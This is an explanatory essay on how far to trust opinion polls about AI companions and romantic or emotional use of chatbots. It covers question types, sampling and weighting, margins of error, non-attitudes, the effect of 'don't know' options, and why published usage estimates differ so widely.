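# How far to trust opinion polls about new uses of AI and relationships with AI

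## What polls about AI relationships measure

Opinion pollsters ask a few hundred or a few thousand people the same questions and estimate from their answers what a much larger population does or thinks. They have long done this for elections and consumer goods. They now also ask about friendship, romance and emotional support from AI, which many respondents have little experience with.

Companion systems are AI products that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build products for this purpose. Character.ai, for example, lets users talk with invented characters. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is also a companion system when someone uses it that way, and general chatbots have many more users. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 44% of US adults said they used ChatGPT and 3% Character.ai.

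### Who runs the polls

Pew, a nonpartisan research institute in Washington, repeatedly surveys Americans about AI and publishes the full wording of its questions. In May 2026, Elon University in North Carolina polled people who use chatbots socially, and *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports the results. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has asked whether it is permissible for people to form a "relationship" with an AI system. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, surveys people around the world about AI.

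Commercial pollsters publish surveys under their own names and also conduct interviews for paying clients. Gallup's newest survey covers young people's friendships online, in person and with AI (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). YouGov publishes its own polls and also conducted the interviews for Elon's.

Campaign groups commission polls to support a case. The National Parents Union hired the firm Echelon Insights to survey 1,511 parents of schoolchildren, and used the results in its *NPU Poll* (2026) to attack a children's online safety bill then before Congress. Businesses with a stake in companion systems run surveys too. In *The State of AI Romance in 2026*, Mercado (2026) surveyed 2,150 US adults and analysed 1,709 responses for a website that reviews AI girlfriend apps and carries affiliate links, which usually pay a site for the customers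 it sends. A Dallas counselling practice has also published a survey.

### Five kinds of question

Reports of these surveys often run together questions that measure different things. Five kinds matter most: behaviour, willingness, judgement, prediction and policy preference.

A behaviour question is about what people do or have done. In February 2026, for example, Pew asked chatbot users whether they ever used chatbots "for companionship", and 8% said yes. Such a question has a true answer, which researchers could in principle check against usage records, though hardly anyone does. Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots?* shows that published estimates of AI companionship or romance range from 1% to 28%. They vary partly because the questions define the behaviour differently.

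Willingness questions ask people to imagine themselves in a situation. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 US citizens, asked whether they "could ever have a romantic relationship with an AI chatbot companion". In response, 78% answered "definitely not", 8% "probably not" and 5% "probably" or "definitely", while 1% said they already had. In a poll a month later, reported in Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026), 8% of Americans said they were at least somewhat likely to consider AI as a romantic partner. These answers can't be checked against any record, because respondents are guessing what they would do in the future.

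A judgement question asks for approval or disapproval, and it matters a good deal what the respondent is judging. Someone can consistently disapprove of companies offering romantic chatbots but accept the people who use them. In February 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked registered voters whether it was "acceptable for technology companies to offer" chatbots that form romantic or erotic relationships with users. Its *Topline Report* (2025) shows that 24% agreed and 61% disagreed. The Collective Intelligence Project asked about the people who form such relationships, and nearly one in five of its global respondents found a romance with an AI acceptable.

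Prediction questions are about the future of society as a whole. YouGov asked 9,912 people in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, Indonesia and Hong Kong whether "AI intimacy companions" would improve human happiness over the next decade. The Tokyo media company Star X Gen commissioned the survey, which covered products ranging from chatbots to sex dolls. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reported that 48% of people aged 18 to 24 expected an improvement through emotional support, compared with a quarter of those aged 55 and over. Someone who expects lonely people to feel better may still not want to try such a product. Pew has asked a related question about the present, and its *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) found that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who turn to them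 for social and mental health support.

Some poll questions measure policy preferences, meaning what people think governments should require or forbid. In the February 2025 voter poll, 82% agreed that under-16s should be prohibited from using romantic or erotic chatbots, a figure that MacKenzie's *Voters Alarmed by AI Chatbots’ Impacts, Polling Finds* lists among the group's main findings. On April 30, 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously passed a bill that would ban AI companions for minors, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The 61% figure from the voter poll measures disapproval of a product whatever the user's age. Neither figure shows how many voters would ban such chatbots for adults.

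Questions about behavior, willingness and approval can get different answers from the same sample. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, about 15% of respondents used AI for emotional support every day, a little over 10% would consider a romance with an AI themselves, and about twice as many found such a romance acceptable. One question can also combine behavior and willingness. YouGov's April poll offered three substantive answers on conversation with AI for companionship: 14% had done it, 14% had not but would consider it, and 69% would not consider it. A headline figure that combined the first two groups would be twice the share who had tried it.

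Polls about willingness are sometimes cited as evidence of behaviour. For example, *AI Relationships*, an article from the American National Standards Institute, has a section on how common AI relationships are. The first figure it lists comes from Joi AI, a companion company, which reported that 80% of Generation Z respondents "would consider marrying an AI partner".

### How a poll is made

Elon's poll shows the usual steps, since Rainie and Husser published their method in detail.

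A pollster first chooses a population, the group that the results are supposed to describe. The Elon poll's population was US adults who use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and who use AI for emotional or social purposes. No list of these people exists, so the researchers had to find them by interviewing a wider group.

YouGov interviewed 4,268 adults from an opt-in panel, whose members have signed up to take online surveys, usually for payment. The main alternative is a probability sample, which a pollster draws at random so that every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew recruits its panel this way, by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. Random recruitment costs much more, but it prevents people from volunteering themselves into the poll.

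Elon first asked people how often they used chatbots and excluded those who used them once a year or less. It then showed the rest a list of social, emotional and personal purposes. Anyone who had used AI for at least one of them in the previous six months counted as a companion user and went on to the main questionnaire. A person could therefore qualify without having anything they would call a relationship with AI.

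After the interviews, the pollster adjusts the sample to resemble the population. YouGov cut Elon's 4,268 interviews to 4,031 by matching respondents to census data on gender, age, race and education, and then gave each person a weight. As a simplified example, suppose women are 51% of the population but only 40% of the sample. Each woman's answer then counts 51/40, or about 1.28 times, and each man's counts 49/60, or about 0.82 times. If 20% of women and 30% of men say yes, the raw result is 26% and the weighted result is 24.9%. In Elon's poll, weighting raised the share of people who qualified as companion users from 24.8% (1,000 of 4,031) to 27%.

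Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster uses. If people who talk to chatbots for company are more likely to join survey panels than others of the same age, sex and education, a poll weighted by those traits will still overcount them.

The last product is the topline, the overall percentage for each answer. A reader has to know its base, the group it is a percentage of. Pew's 8% for companionship is a share of chatbot users, which equals 4% of all US adults because only about half of adults use chatbots. Elon's 27% is a share of adults who use the internet. Toplines can also be incomplete. YouGov gave results for 23 questions in its April document and stated there that it had left out another 58.

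### Margin of error and total error

Two random samples from the same population will give slightly different results by luck. The margin of error measures that variation. For a proportion p in a simple random sample of n people, the usual formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

The square root is the standard deviation of the result over many repeated samples. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin of error, and the true value would fall within that margin of the result in about 95% of those samples. With 1,000 people and a result of 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. Because the sample size n is under the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many interviews.

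The margin of error is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. For Pew's 4%, with 5,119 people, the formula gives about half a point. The margin is larger for smaller groups. It is 1.6 points for Pew's whole sample but 2.2 for the 2,605 chatbot users alone, as Good Morning America reported.

Most published margins of error are wider than the simple formula gives, because weighting counts some answers more than others, which leaves less independent information in the sample.

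| Poll | People | Simple formula at 50% | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 | ±1.4 | ±1.6 |
| Rainie and Husser, May 2026 | 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±3.7 |
| YouGov, April 2026 | 1,082 | ±3.0 | ±3.9 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, February 2025 | about 2,075 | ±2.2 | ±2 |

YouGov published enough detail to reproduce its margin of error, 3.9 points. Its weights average 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.848. A standard approximation multiplies the simple margin, 2.98 points, by √(1 + 0.848²), or 1.31, which gives 3.9. The 1,082 interviews therefore carry about as much information as 630 from a simple random sample. YouGov also showed each person only 15 of the 23 tasks on its list, so about 700 people saw the item on companionship, and the margin around its 14% is roughly 3.4 points. Americans for Responsible Innovation published a margin for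 its voter poll that is slightly below the simple formula's, so it includes no allowance for weighting.

Even a correct margin of error covers only the chance variation in who gets sampled. Total error also includes bias, which pushes the result in the same direction however many people take part. Bias can come from a panel that attracts heavy chatbot users, a leading question, dishonest answers, or opinions that respondents make up on the spot. Rainie and Husser acknowledge in their method note that surveys carry coverage and measurement error as well as sampling error, and that these are "unmeasurable".

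Interviewing more people does not correct a bias in who joins a panel, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10% of a population has used a companion system, but the people who join a certain panel are keener on technology, and 14% of them have. A poll of 1,000 panel members would give about 14%, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. A poll of 100,000 would also give about 14%, with a margin of 0.2. The larger poll is still four points wrong, but its narrower margin makes it look more reliable. Statisticians calculate the typical total error as the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard deviation due to chance (the margin of error divided by 1.96). Here, a hundred times as many interviews reduces that error only from 4.15 points to 4.00.

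### The quality of existing polls

The fullest review of how researchers poll people about AI is *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It uses AI SHARE, a database that a lab at Purdue University built with partners at other universities. The database holds about 1,800 questions from 218 English-language studies dated 2014 to 2023, 189 of which are surveys of the general public.

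The 112 studies have a poor record on sampling. Only 18% used probability samples. Another 39% recruited people online and used quotas or adjustments to make the sample more representative, while 43% recruited online and did neither. The questions also have weaknesses. Only 7% dealt with behaviour, while 88% dealt with what people know or believe, and only 11% offered "I don't know" as an answer.

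These figures need some care when applied to AI companions. Academics produced 92% of the 189 public surveys, so the database is a poor guide to the commercial and campaign polls that supply many of the headlines. It also stops in 2023, and the GovAI review lists public views of AI companions, and how widely people use them, among its open questions. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, written by the database's builders, describes it as continuously updated but gives the same 218 studies and the same final year. Schiff, one of its creators, lists the dataset as still under development on the page *Research Outputs*.

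aiEDU's *K-12 AI Research Atlas*, a newer collection, covers 360 studies of AI in schools from 2023 to 2026. Of the 267 it classes as probability or non-probability surveys, 81 (30%) used probability samples. That is a higher share than in AI SHARE, but it is weak evidence that practice has improved, because the two collections cover different topics and classify studies differently. The atlas also marks 279 of its 360 studies as needing a caveat whenever someone cites them.

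## How people answer questions they have not thought about

Few AI survey questions offer "I don't know" as an answer, so most ask for an opinion even from people who have never considered the subject. Some of the views in poll results therefore did not exist until a pollster asked for them. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes, as distinct from attitudes, which are evaluations that people already hold and would give again on another day. Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about how common non-attitudes are.

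### Converse's theory

The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he analysed a survey that had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% of people stayed on the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

Ordinary changes of mind do not explain these shifts in people's answers well. Smith (1981) summarised Converse's reasons in *Nonattitudes*, a review for the US National Academy of Sciences. The national totals hardly moved, so changes of mind in one direction would have had to cancel out those in the other almost exactly. Answers from 1956 also predicted answers from 1960 about as well as they predicted answers from 1958. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers would have predicted the 1960 answers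 less well.

Converse proposed that each question split the public into people whose views never changed and people who had no view and answered more or less at random, out of courtesy to the interviewer or to avoid looking ignorant. He used the third interview, in 1960, to test this. If he was right, everyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. The prediction matched the data almost perfectly for a question on whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse estimated that under 20% of the electorate had a real view on that question. The prediction fit other issues less well, and he inferred that a few people had genuinely changed their minds on those.

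Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they favour allowing companies to sell AI partners. Half have no view and pick a side at random. Of the other half, 30% are in favour. Because of the guesses, the poll would show about 40% in favour.

| Group | People | Answer "in favour" | Switch sides on a second asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No view, pick at random | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Hold a view, in favour | 150 | 150 | 0 |
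| Hold a view, against | 350 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole sample | 1,000 | 400 | 250 |

Suppose that in a poll of 1,000 people, 150 favour a new use of AI, 350 oppose it, and 500 have no view and pick one of the two answers at random. The poll would find about 40% in favour, although only 15% hold that view. A second poll of the same people would find about 40% again, which would make the result look reliable even though about a quarter of the respondents had changed sides. Of the roughly 750 people who gave the same answer twice, about 250 would be guessers who happened to repeat themselves.

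In general, if a share g of the sample guesses and a share s of everyone else is in favour, then

topline = g/2 + (1 − g) × s

Random guessing between two answers pulls a poll's results towards 50%, which makes unpopular views look more common than they are. If 20% of the sample guesses and 10% of the rest find something acceptable, the poll will show 18% finding it acceptable.

The formula can also set an upper limit on how many respondents guessed. In YouGov's April poll, only about 6% of respondents said that they could have a romantic relationship with a chatbot or already had one. If guessers gave one of those answers half the time, they made up at most 12% of the sample. Most people seem to have a ready answer about their own love lives. They probably have less basis for an answer about how companion systems affect strangers, or what a law on such systems should require. This fits a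 pattern that Smith found in the work of Converse and his colleagues, who expected steadier answers on matters close to everyday life.

### The case against the questions

In 1975 another political scientist, Christopher Achen, reanalysed Converse's data and argued that people hold real attitudes, but that vague questions with crude answer choices measure them badly. Someone who is mildly wary of AI companions might tick "agree" in one interview and "disagree" in the next without changing their opinion.

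The two theories can be hard to tell apart. Suppose that all 1,000 people in the example hold a view, that 36% are in favour, and that the question records the wrong side 15% of the time. The share recorded in favour is again 40%, because 0.36 × 0.85 + 0.64 × 0.15 ≈ 0.40. About a quarter of respondents again switch sides. Converse's test with a third interview also gives the same result. For anyone who switched, one of the two answers was a mistake, and it is equally likely to be either one, so the later answer does not help predict the third.

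Asking several questions on the same subject separates the theories. If some people are guessing, the majority of their five answers is also a guess, so a quarter of the sample would still switch sides between two occasions. If people hold real views, their errors tend to cancel. With independent errors and a 15% error rate on each question, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 3% of the time, and only about 5% of people would appear to switch.

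In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged many questions from American election surveys within broad areas such as economic policy and moral issues. They found that people's positions were much more stable than answers to single questions had indicated. The measured positions became more stable as they added questions, until they were nearly as stable as party loyalty.

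This is strong evidence that people have lasting outlooks on subjects that politicians have argued about for decades, but weaker evidence about any one question. A person can be consistently suspicious of new technology and still have no view on whether a companion app should carry a warning label. Most polls about AI relationships ask only one question on each point, so a single answer is an unreliable measurement even if Achen was right.

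Smith, who reviewed the dispute before the 2008 work, thought the evidence for hidden non-attitudes was substantial but doubted Converse's sharp division of the public. He saw a continuum from no opinion, through weak and changeable opinions, to settled convictions.

### Opinions about laws that do not exist

Pollsters can ensure that respondents have no prior view by asking about something that does not exist. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati told people that some wanted the "1975 Public Affairs Act" repealed and asked whether they agreed, a wording that Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* reproduces. Smith recorded that 33% of a sample from the Cincinnati area took a side, although there was no such act. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about two real bills that almost nobody had heard of, the Agricultural Trade Act and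 the Monetary Control Act, and between 26% and 31% of a national sample gave an opinion.

The share of people who give an opinion on an invented issue depends heavily on how easy it is to decline. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Patten Smith, 2010) reports that the share fell from about a third to about a tenth when the American researchers explicitly offered "no opinion". The paper also presents the first such test on the British public. Interviewers asked about an invented Monetary Control Bill or Agricultural Trade Bill, using a five-point scale with "neither support nor oppose" in the middle. Only 15% took a side on the first and 11% on the second. Between a fifth and a quarter chose the middle answer, which Sturgis and Smith interpreted as a way to register uncertainty without admitting ignorance.

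People do not seem to answer these questions at random, since supporters of the invented monetary bill outnumbered opponents by two to one and random answers would have split evenly. According to Smith, respondents guess what an unfamiliar name refers to and then answer from a general opinion they already have. In Schuman and Presser's study, many respondents thought the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation, was a measure against inflation. They supported it because they disliked inflation.

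A hint from a trusted politician can also lead people to give opinions on something they know nothing about. When the Washington Post asked about the fictitious Public Affairs Act in 1995 and told people that President Clinton wanted it repealed, 43% offered an opinion. Brookings notes that Democrats sided with him and Republicans did not. YouGov later asked about the act in Britain, and Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* reported that 9% backed repeal and 9% opposed it. Among Labour voters given no hint, 12% backed repeal and 11% opposed it. Among those told that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, 10% backed it and 24% opposed it. Among those told that some Labour politicians wanted repeal, 19% backed it and 4% opposed it. The party subsamples were small, but the shifts were large and in the expected directions.

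These percentages do not carry over directly to companion systems, which exist and which many people have at least read about. But the experiments show that people with no prior view of a subject can still give answers that look coherent and even correlate with party or age. Consistent differences between groups therefore do not prove that respondents had thought about the matter.

Interest in politics, as well as lack of knowledge, can lead people to give opinions on issues they have not thought about. Sturgis and Smith found that respondents who scored higher on a short political quiz were less likely to give an opinion on the invented agricultural bill, but those who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on either bill. For the agricultural bill, the effect of interest was stronger when interviewers asked about interest first, perhaps because people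 who had just said they were interested felt obliged to have an opinion. A poll that opens by asking how closely people follow AI news could similarly make them more likely to give opinions on later questions.

### Answers from the top of the head

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) is the most influential attempt to explain both the instability and the pattern in people's answers. Zaller and Feldman proposed that most people have conflicting views on most political issues and answer from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads at that moment. This theory drops the assumption that people already hold opinions as specific as the questions pollsters ask.

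Someone asked about AI companions might think of a lonely widower, a news story about a teenager's death, or a film. Each is a consideration, meaning a reason to lean one way or the other. The person makes a quick judgement from the few that come to mind and picks the closest answer on offer. On another day, or if the previous question was different, other considerations come to mind. When interviewers have invited people to talk through standard policy questions, people have regularly raised points on both sides.

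In a simple model of this process, a woman has ten considerations about AI companions, six of them unfavourable. When a pollster asks her opinion, she recalls three at random and goes with the majority. She will answer unfavourably two times out of three, and if the pollster asks her twice, there is a 44% chance that her answers will differ. A man with nine unfavourable considerations out of ten will always answer unfavourably, because at least two of any three he recalls will be unfavourable. Neither of them is guessing or reporting a ready-made verdict. His answers are more consistent because his considerations are more one-sided.

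This account accommodates both sides of the older debate. Zaller (2012) traced the key ideas of his book on public opinion, including top-of-the-head attitudes, to earlier studies, among them Converse's and Achen's. On this account, a poll result of 60% against AI companions may mean that 60% of the public are opposed, but it may equally mean that nearly everybody is torn and unfavourable thoughts came to mind a little more often that week.

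### What a "not sure" option reveals

Pollsters can let people say that they have no view, as Pew did in June 2026 when it asked whether AI chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress. Yam reported that 27% of US adults were not sure about loneliness, 33% about depression and 31% about stress. On loneliness, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt, 19% said help and 14% said neither. In the same order, the figures were 36%, 17% and 14% for depression, and 29%, 22% and 18% for stress. Pew surveyed 3,488 people from its randomly recruited panel, and *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) gave a margin of error of 1.8 points.

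Pessimists about chatbots' effect on loneliness outnumber optimists two to one but are well short of a majority. If Pew had offered only "help" and "hurt", and the people who answered "neither" or "not sure" had split evenly, about 60% would have said "hurt". If they had split two to one, like the people who took a side, it would have been 67%. Either result would have supported a headline that most Americans think chatbots harm lonely people.

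In May 2026, Elon University asked 1,505 adults a forced-choice question about AI in general. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 64% chose the statement that AI would undermine our sense of purpose and meaning by replacing people in most tasks. The other 36% chose the opposing statement, that AI would help us find greater purpose by freeing us from most routine tasks. The two figures add up to 100%, so nobody was counted as undecided or as thinking both statements partly true.

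Another item in the same survey suggests how many such people there may have been. Elon asked how confident people were that others would keep their sense of motivation and purpose as AI advances. This time 46% were not confident and 15% were, which leaves 39% in neither group. Some of them may have been mildly confident, and the two questions are not identical. Still, only 15% of the public were optimistic about human purpose on this item, compared with 36% on the other.

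A "not sure" option matters even more for comparisons between groups. Pew's loneliness question gave these results by age (the last column is calculated from the others):

| Age | Hurt | Help | Not sure | "Hurt" as a share of those choosing hurt or help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 49% | 23% | 15% | 68% |
| 30–49 | 40% | 23% | 25% | 63% |
| 50–64 | 36% | 19% | 29% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 32% | 11% | 40% | 74% |

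The youngest adults are the most likely to answer "hurt" and the oldest the least likely. But among people who took a side, the oldest are the most negative. The 17-point gap between young and old in the first column comes from older people's uncertainty and is little evidence that they are more optimistic.

Pollsters have a reason to leave out "don't know" as an answer. In a 2002 paper based on face-to-face and telephone surveys, Jon Krosnick and colleagues concluded that people mostly use the option to avoid thinking about the question. Respondents who do have a preference choose it to save effort, so the pollster loses their answers without getting better data.

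In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) put eight policy questions, on subjects from abortion to the estate tax, to 4,810 members of an American online panel. A random half saw a "don't know" option. The other half could only answer or skip, and they skipped just 10 of the 19,240 times they were asked a question. In the half that saw the option, 15% of responses were "don't know" or a skip. The share was about 6% on the minimum wage and 38.5% on the estate tax. One participant, who had said "don't know" about the estate tax and was later asked again without that option, wrote to complain: "I did not change from not knowing to knowing".

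The "don't know" option cut average support for the policies from 67.3% to 58.8%. The majority for repealing the estate tax disappeared, and "don't know" became the most common answer to that question. But among people who gave an opinion, the balance between supporters and opponents moved by only about one point on average, too little to rule out chance. Krosnick's advice therefore holds up fairly well for finding out which side is ahead, but it can badly mislead anyone who wants to say that a majority of the public backs something.

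Whether a poll offers a "don't know" option can change the results among people who know little about politics. Those who could answer at most one of five factual questions about politics split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax when the option was missing. When it was offered, only 39% of those who gave a view wanted to keep the tax, a shift of 10 points. Elkjær and Wlezien estimated that 37% of the people who would have said "don't know" but lacked the chance picked a side at random, while the rest had a preference. The share of random answers was 73% among the least informed and 4% among the best informed. These estimates assume that people who would have used "don't know" as a shortcut hold the same mix of views as everybody else.

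In Pew's survey, 27% of adults were unsure how companion chatbots affect loneliness. That share lies between those for capital gains tax (20%) and the estate tax, the two subjects on which Elkjær and Wlezien's respondents were least sure, so this is among the questions where a "don't know" option changes the result most. If 37% of Pew's unsure adults would have guessed without that option, the guessers would make up about 10% of the public. This is only a rough estimate, since the 37% comes from questions about public policy.

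People who answer "not sure" may still have thought about the question. The national election survey of 1956 separated people without an opinion from people who felt that it depended, and Smith calculated that about a third of those who took no side were ambivalent. In a later study of wind energy, interviewers put the share at 45%. The question of chatbots and loneliness is partly factual, so a careful person may also answer "not sure" because the evidence seems incomplete.

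Analysts often drop respondents who give no opinion, but they should not. In *A Bourdieusian theory on communicating an opinion about AI governance*, Binst, Bircan and Smets (2025) examined who gives an opinion about AI in the EU's Eurobarometer surveys. The main survey had 27,382 respondents. People in higher social positions were more likely to give an opinion, as were people who felt that they understood politics and science. Binst and colleagues point to an earlier analysis of public attitudes to AI whose sample fell from 27,901 people to 16,672 after missing answers were removed. Results from the remaining 60% overrepresent people who are more confident and in higher social positions.

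### Firm and mushy opinions

A pollster can ask people how firmly they hold the opinion they have just given, instead of letting them opt out. Daniel Yankelovich, whose firm conducted Time magazine's polls, developed the mushiness index to do this in the early 1980s. In MediaPost's *Mushiness*, a former head of the firm lists the four things it measures: whether the issue affects respondents personally, how much they feel they know about it, whether they discuss it with other people, and whether they might change their minds. The index measures how informed people feel, and people with wrong facts can hold very firm opinions. Time paid for the two years of research behind the index but never printed it beside its poll results.

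Asking people to assess their own opinions has weaknesses. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, 91% of those who gave an opinion said they were fairly or extremely sure of it, and even on the estate tax 79% did. In Sturgis and Smith's study, politically interested respondents were the most willing to give an opinion on a bill that did not exist. The index partly addresses this by asking about more than confidence, and its question about personal relevance seems especially useful for AI.

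The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Almost everyone in the 27% left AI out of their top two. Many of them may have chosen "likely" without holding a belief that affects their other opinions, but a voter can also sincerely fear a distant catastrophe and still rank rent and health care higher. Low priority alone therefore does not show that a voter has no real opinion. Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical to people until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. If he is right, current headline results on AI policy are a poor forecast of what voters would say after a crisis.

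In MediaPost's *In AI We Trust, Or Not*, a columnist applies the idea of mushiness to distrust of AI as a whole, and suggests that what looks like distrust in American polls may be mostly unfamiliarity. The columnist cites a survey by the market research firm Kantar, in which 86% of frequent AI users were positive about AI becoming a bigger part of people's lives, against 44% of infrequent users. Frequent users were also more open to an AI boyfriend, girlfriend or friend. The columnist argues that if familiarity produces trust, policy should speed up people's exposure to AI.

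The column itself notes that frequent users may have been favourable to begin with, which could produce a gap of this size without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that half of 1,000 people like AI from the start, and that 60% of them become frequent users, compared with 20% of the people who dislike it. Of the 400 frequent users, 300 like AI, or 75%. Of the 600 infrequent users, 200 like it, or 33%. The gap is 42 points, the same as Kantar's. Only studies that follow the same people as they start to use AI can show how much of the difference comes from experience.

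Pew's age figures also suggest that familiarity does not always lead to trust. Adults under 30 are more likely than older people to use chatbots for emotional support, and only 15% were unsure whether chatbots help or hurt lonely people. Yet 49% said "hurt", the highest share of any age group. Yam does not separate users from non-users within that group, so the "hurt" answers may come from young people who have seen their friends use chatbots but don't use them themselves.

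## What respondents take "AI" and "companion" to mean

Respondents often have different things in mind when they answer questions about AI companions. One reads "companion" and pictures an invented girlfriend in an app, while another remembers chatting with ChatGPT on a dull evening. Even if both hold firm views and answer honestly, it makes little sense to combine their answers into a single percentage.

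Published estimates of how many people use AI for companionship range from 4% to 72%, mostly because pollsters counted different things as companionship. Differences in respondents' age and country explain less of the variation.

### Estimates from 4% to 72%

The lowest figure is the Pew Research Center's 4% of US adults, from February 2026. Pew asked, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?", and people answered yes or no to each use. In the same list, 10% of adults said they used chatbots "for emotional support or advice". Pew had asked Americans aged 13 to 17 about similar uses a few months earlier. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reported that 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation.

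Elon University's 27% covers far more. It counts anyone who reported at least one of seven purposes. The first on Rainie and Husser's list was amusement or entertainment, and the others were sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, companionship when lonely, discussing feelings, roleplay and romantic chat.

Gallup's 33% is for young people in 16 countries. Antipov (2026), in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, a Russian news report, says the sample was 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 and that the 33% had used AI for friendly conversation. Gault writes in one place that they "had an AI companion" and in another that they used AI as a companion. These claims differ because someone who has a companion presumably goes back to it, while someone who has used AI as a companion may have done so only once. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, published a similar result for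 11 countries in September 2026, and Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) also described the young people as having a companion.

The highest figure, 72%, is for American teenagers and comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025). Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families and campaigns on children's safety, paid for the survey with foundation money. It ran another survey in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026), asking about separate uses of AI in questions that did not mention companions.

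| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 US adults, mostly online, some by phone | Uses chatbots "for companionship" | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | Same people | Uses chatbots "for emotional support or advice" | 10% |
| McClain and colleagues | 25 September–9 October 2025 | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17, online | Has ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
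| Rainie and Husser | 18–22 May 2026 | 4,031 US adults who use the internet, online | Any of seven uses in six months, including amusement | 27% |
| Common Sense Media | 18–26 March 2026 | 1,204 US children aged 9–17 | Ever uses AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems" | 32% |
| Gallup, in Antipov | 28 May–21 August 2026 | 15,925 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries, online | Has used AI as a companion | 33% |
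| Robb and Mann | April–May 2025 | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13–17 | Has ever interacted with an "AI companion", after reading a definition | 72% |

Common Sense Media published its 2026 result as 37% of children who use AI. The 32% in the table is the share of all children, calculated as 37% of the 86% who use AI.

Three of the surveys, and Young Life's, reported figures of about a third, but their agreement is mostly a coincidence rather than confirmation. One figure is for children who have talked to AI about a problem, another is for adults and includes people who only wanted entertainment, and the other two cover different sets of countries.

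### Comparing the same uses

Elon's figure of 27% of adults online is nearly seven times Pew's 4% of all adults, but the two surveys' results are close for particular uses. Among the people Rainie and Husser classed as companion users, 20% had used AI for companionship when they felt lonely. That is 5.4% of adults online, compared with Pew's 4% of all adults. Among the same companion users, 38% had asked AI for advice on personal matters, or 10.3% of adults online. Pew found 10% for emotional support or advice.

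The same exercise works for teenagers. Robb and Mann asked what their respondents did with AI companions, and 12% of all teenagers surveyed ticked emotional or mental health support, the same share as in Pew's survey. Conversation or social practice was ticked by 18%, compared with 16% for casual conversation in Pew's survey.

| Closest matching uses | Pew | Survey with the larger headline |
|---|---|---|
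| Adults: companionship | 4% | 5% (Elon) |
| Adults: emotional support or personal advice | 10% | 10% (Elon) |
| Teenagers: emotional support | 12% | 12% (Common Sense Media, 2025) |
| Teenagers: casual conversation or conversation practice | 16% | 18% (Common Sense Media, 2025) |

For adults, the two headline figures are 23 points apart. Moving from Elon's broad definition to its loneliness item removes 21.6 of those points, which leaves 1.4 for all the other differences, including Elon's opt-in panel, its six-month limit, its exclusion of people who are offline and the three months between the surveys. This division is approximate because the matched items are not identical (companionship "when lonely" is narrower than companionship, for instance) and because errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

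Entertainment may explain why Elon's group is so large. Of the companion users, 66% had used AI for entertainment. As many as 62% may have qualified through entertainment alone, because only the 38% who asked for personal advice are certain to have had another reason. So the share of online adults who used AI for any of the other six purposes is between 10% and 27%.

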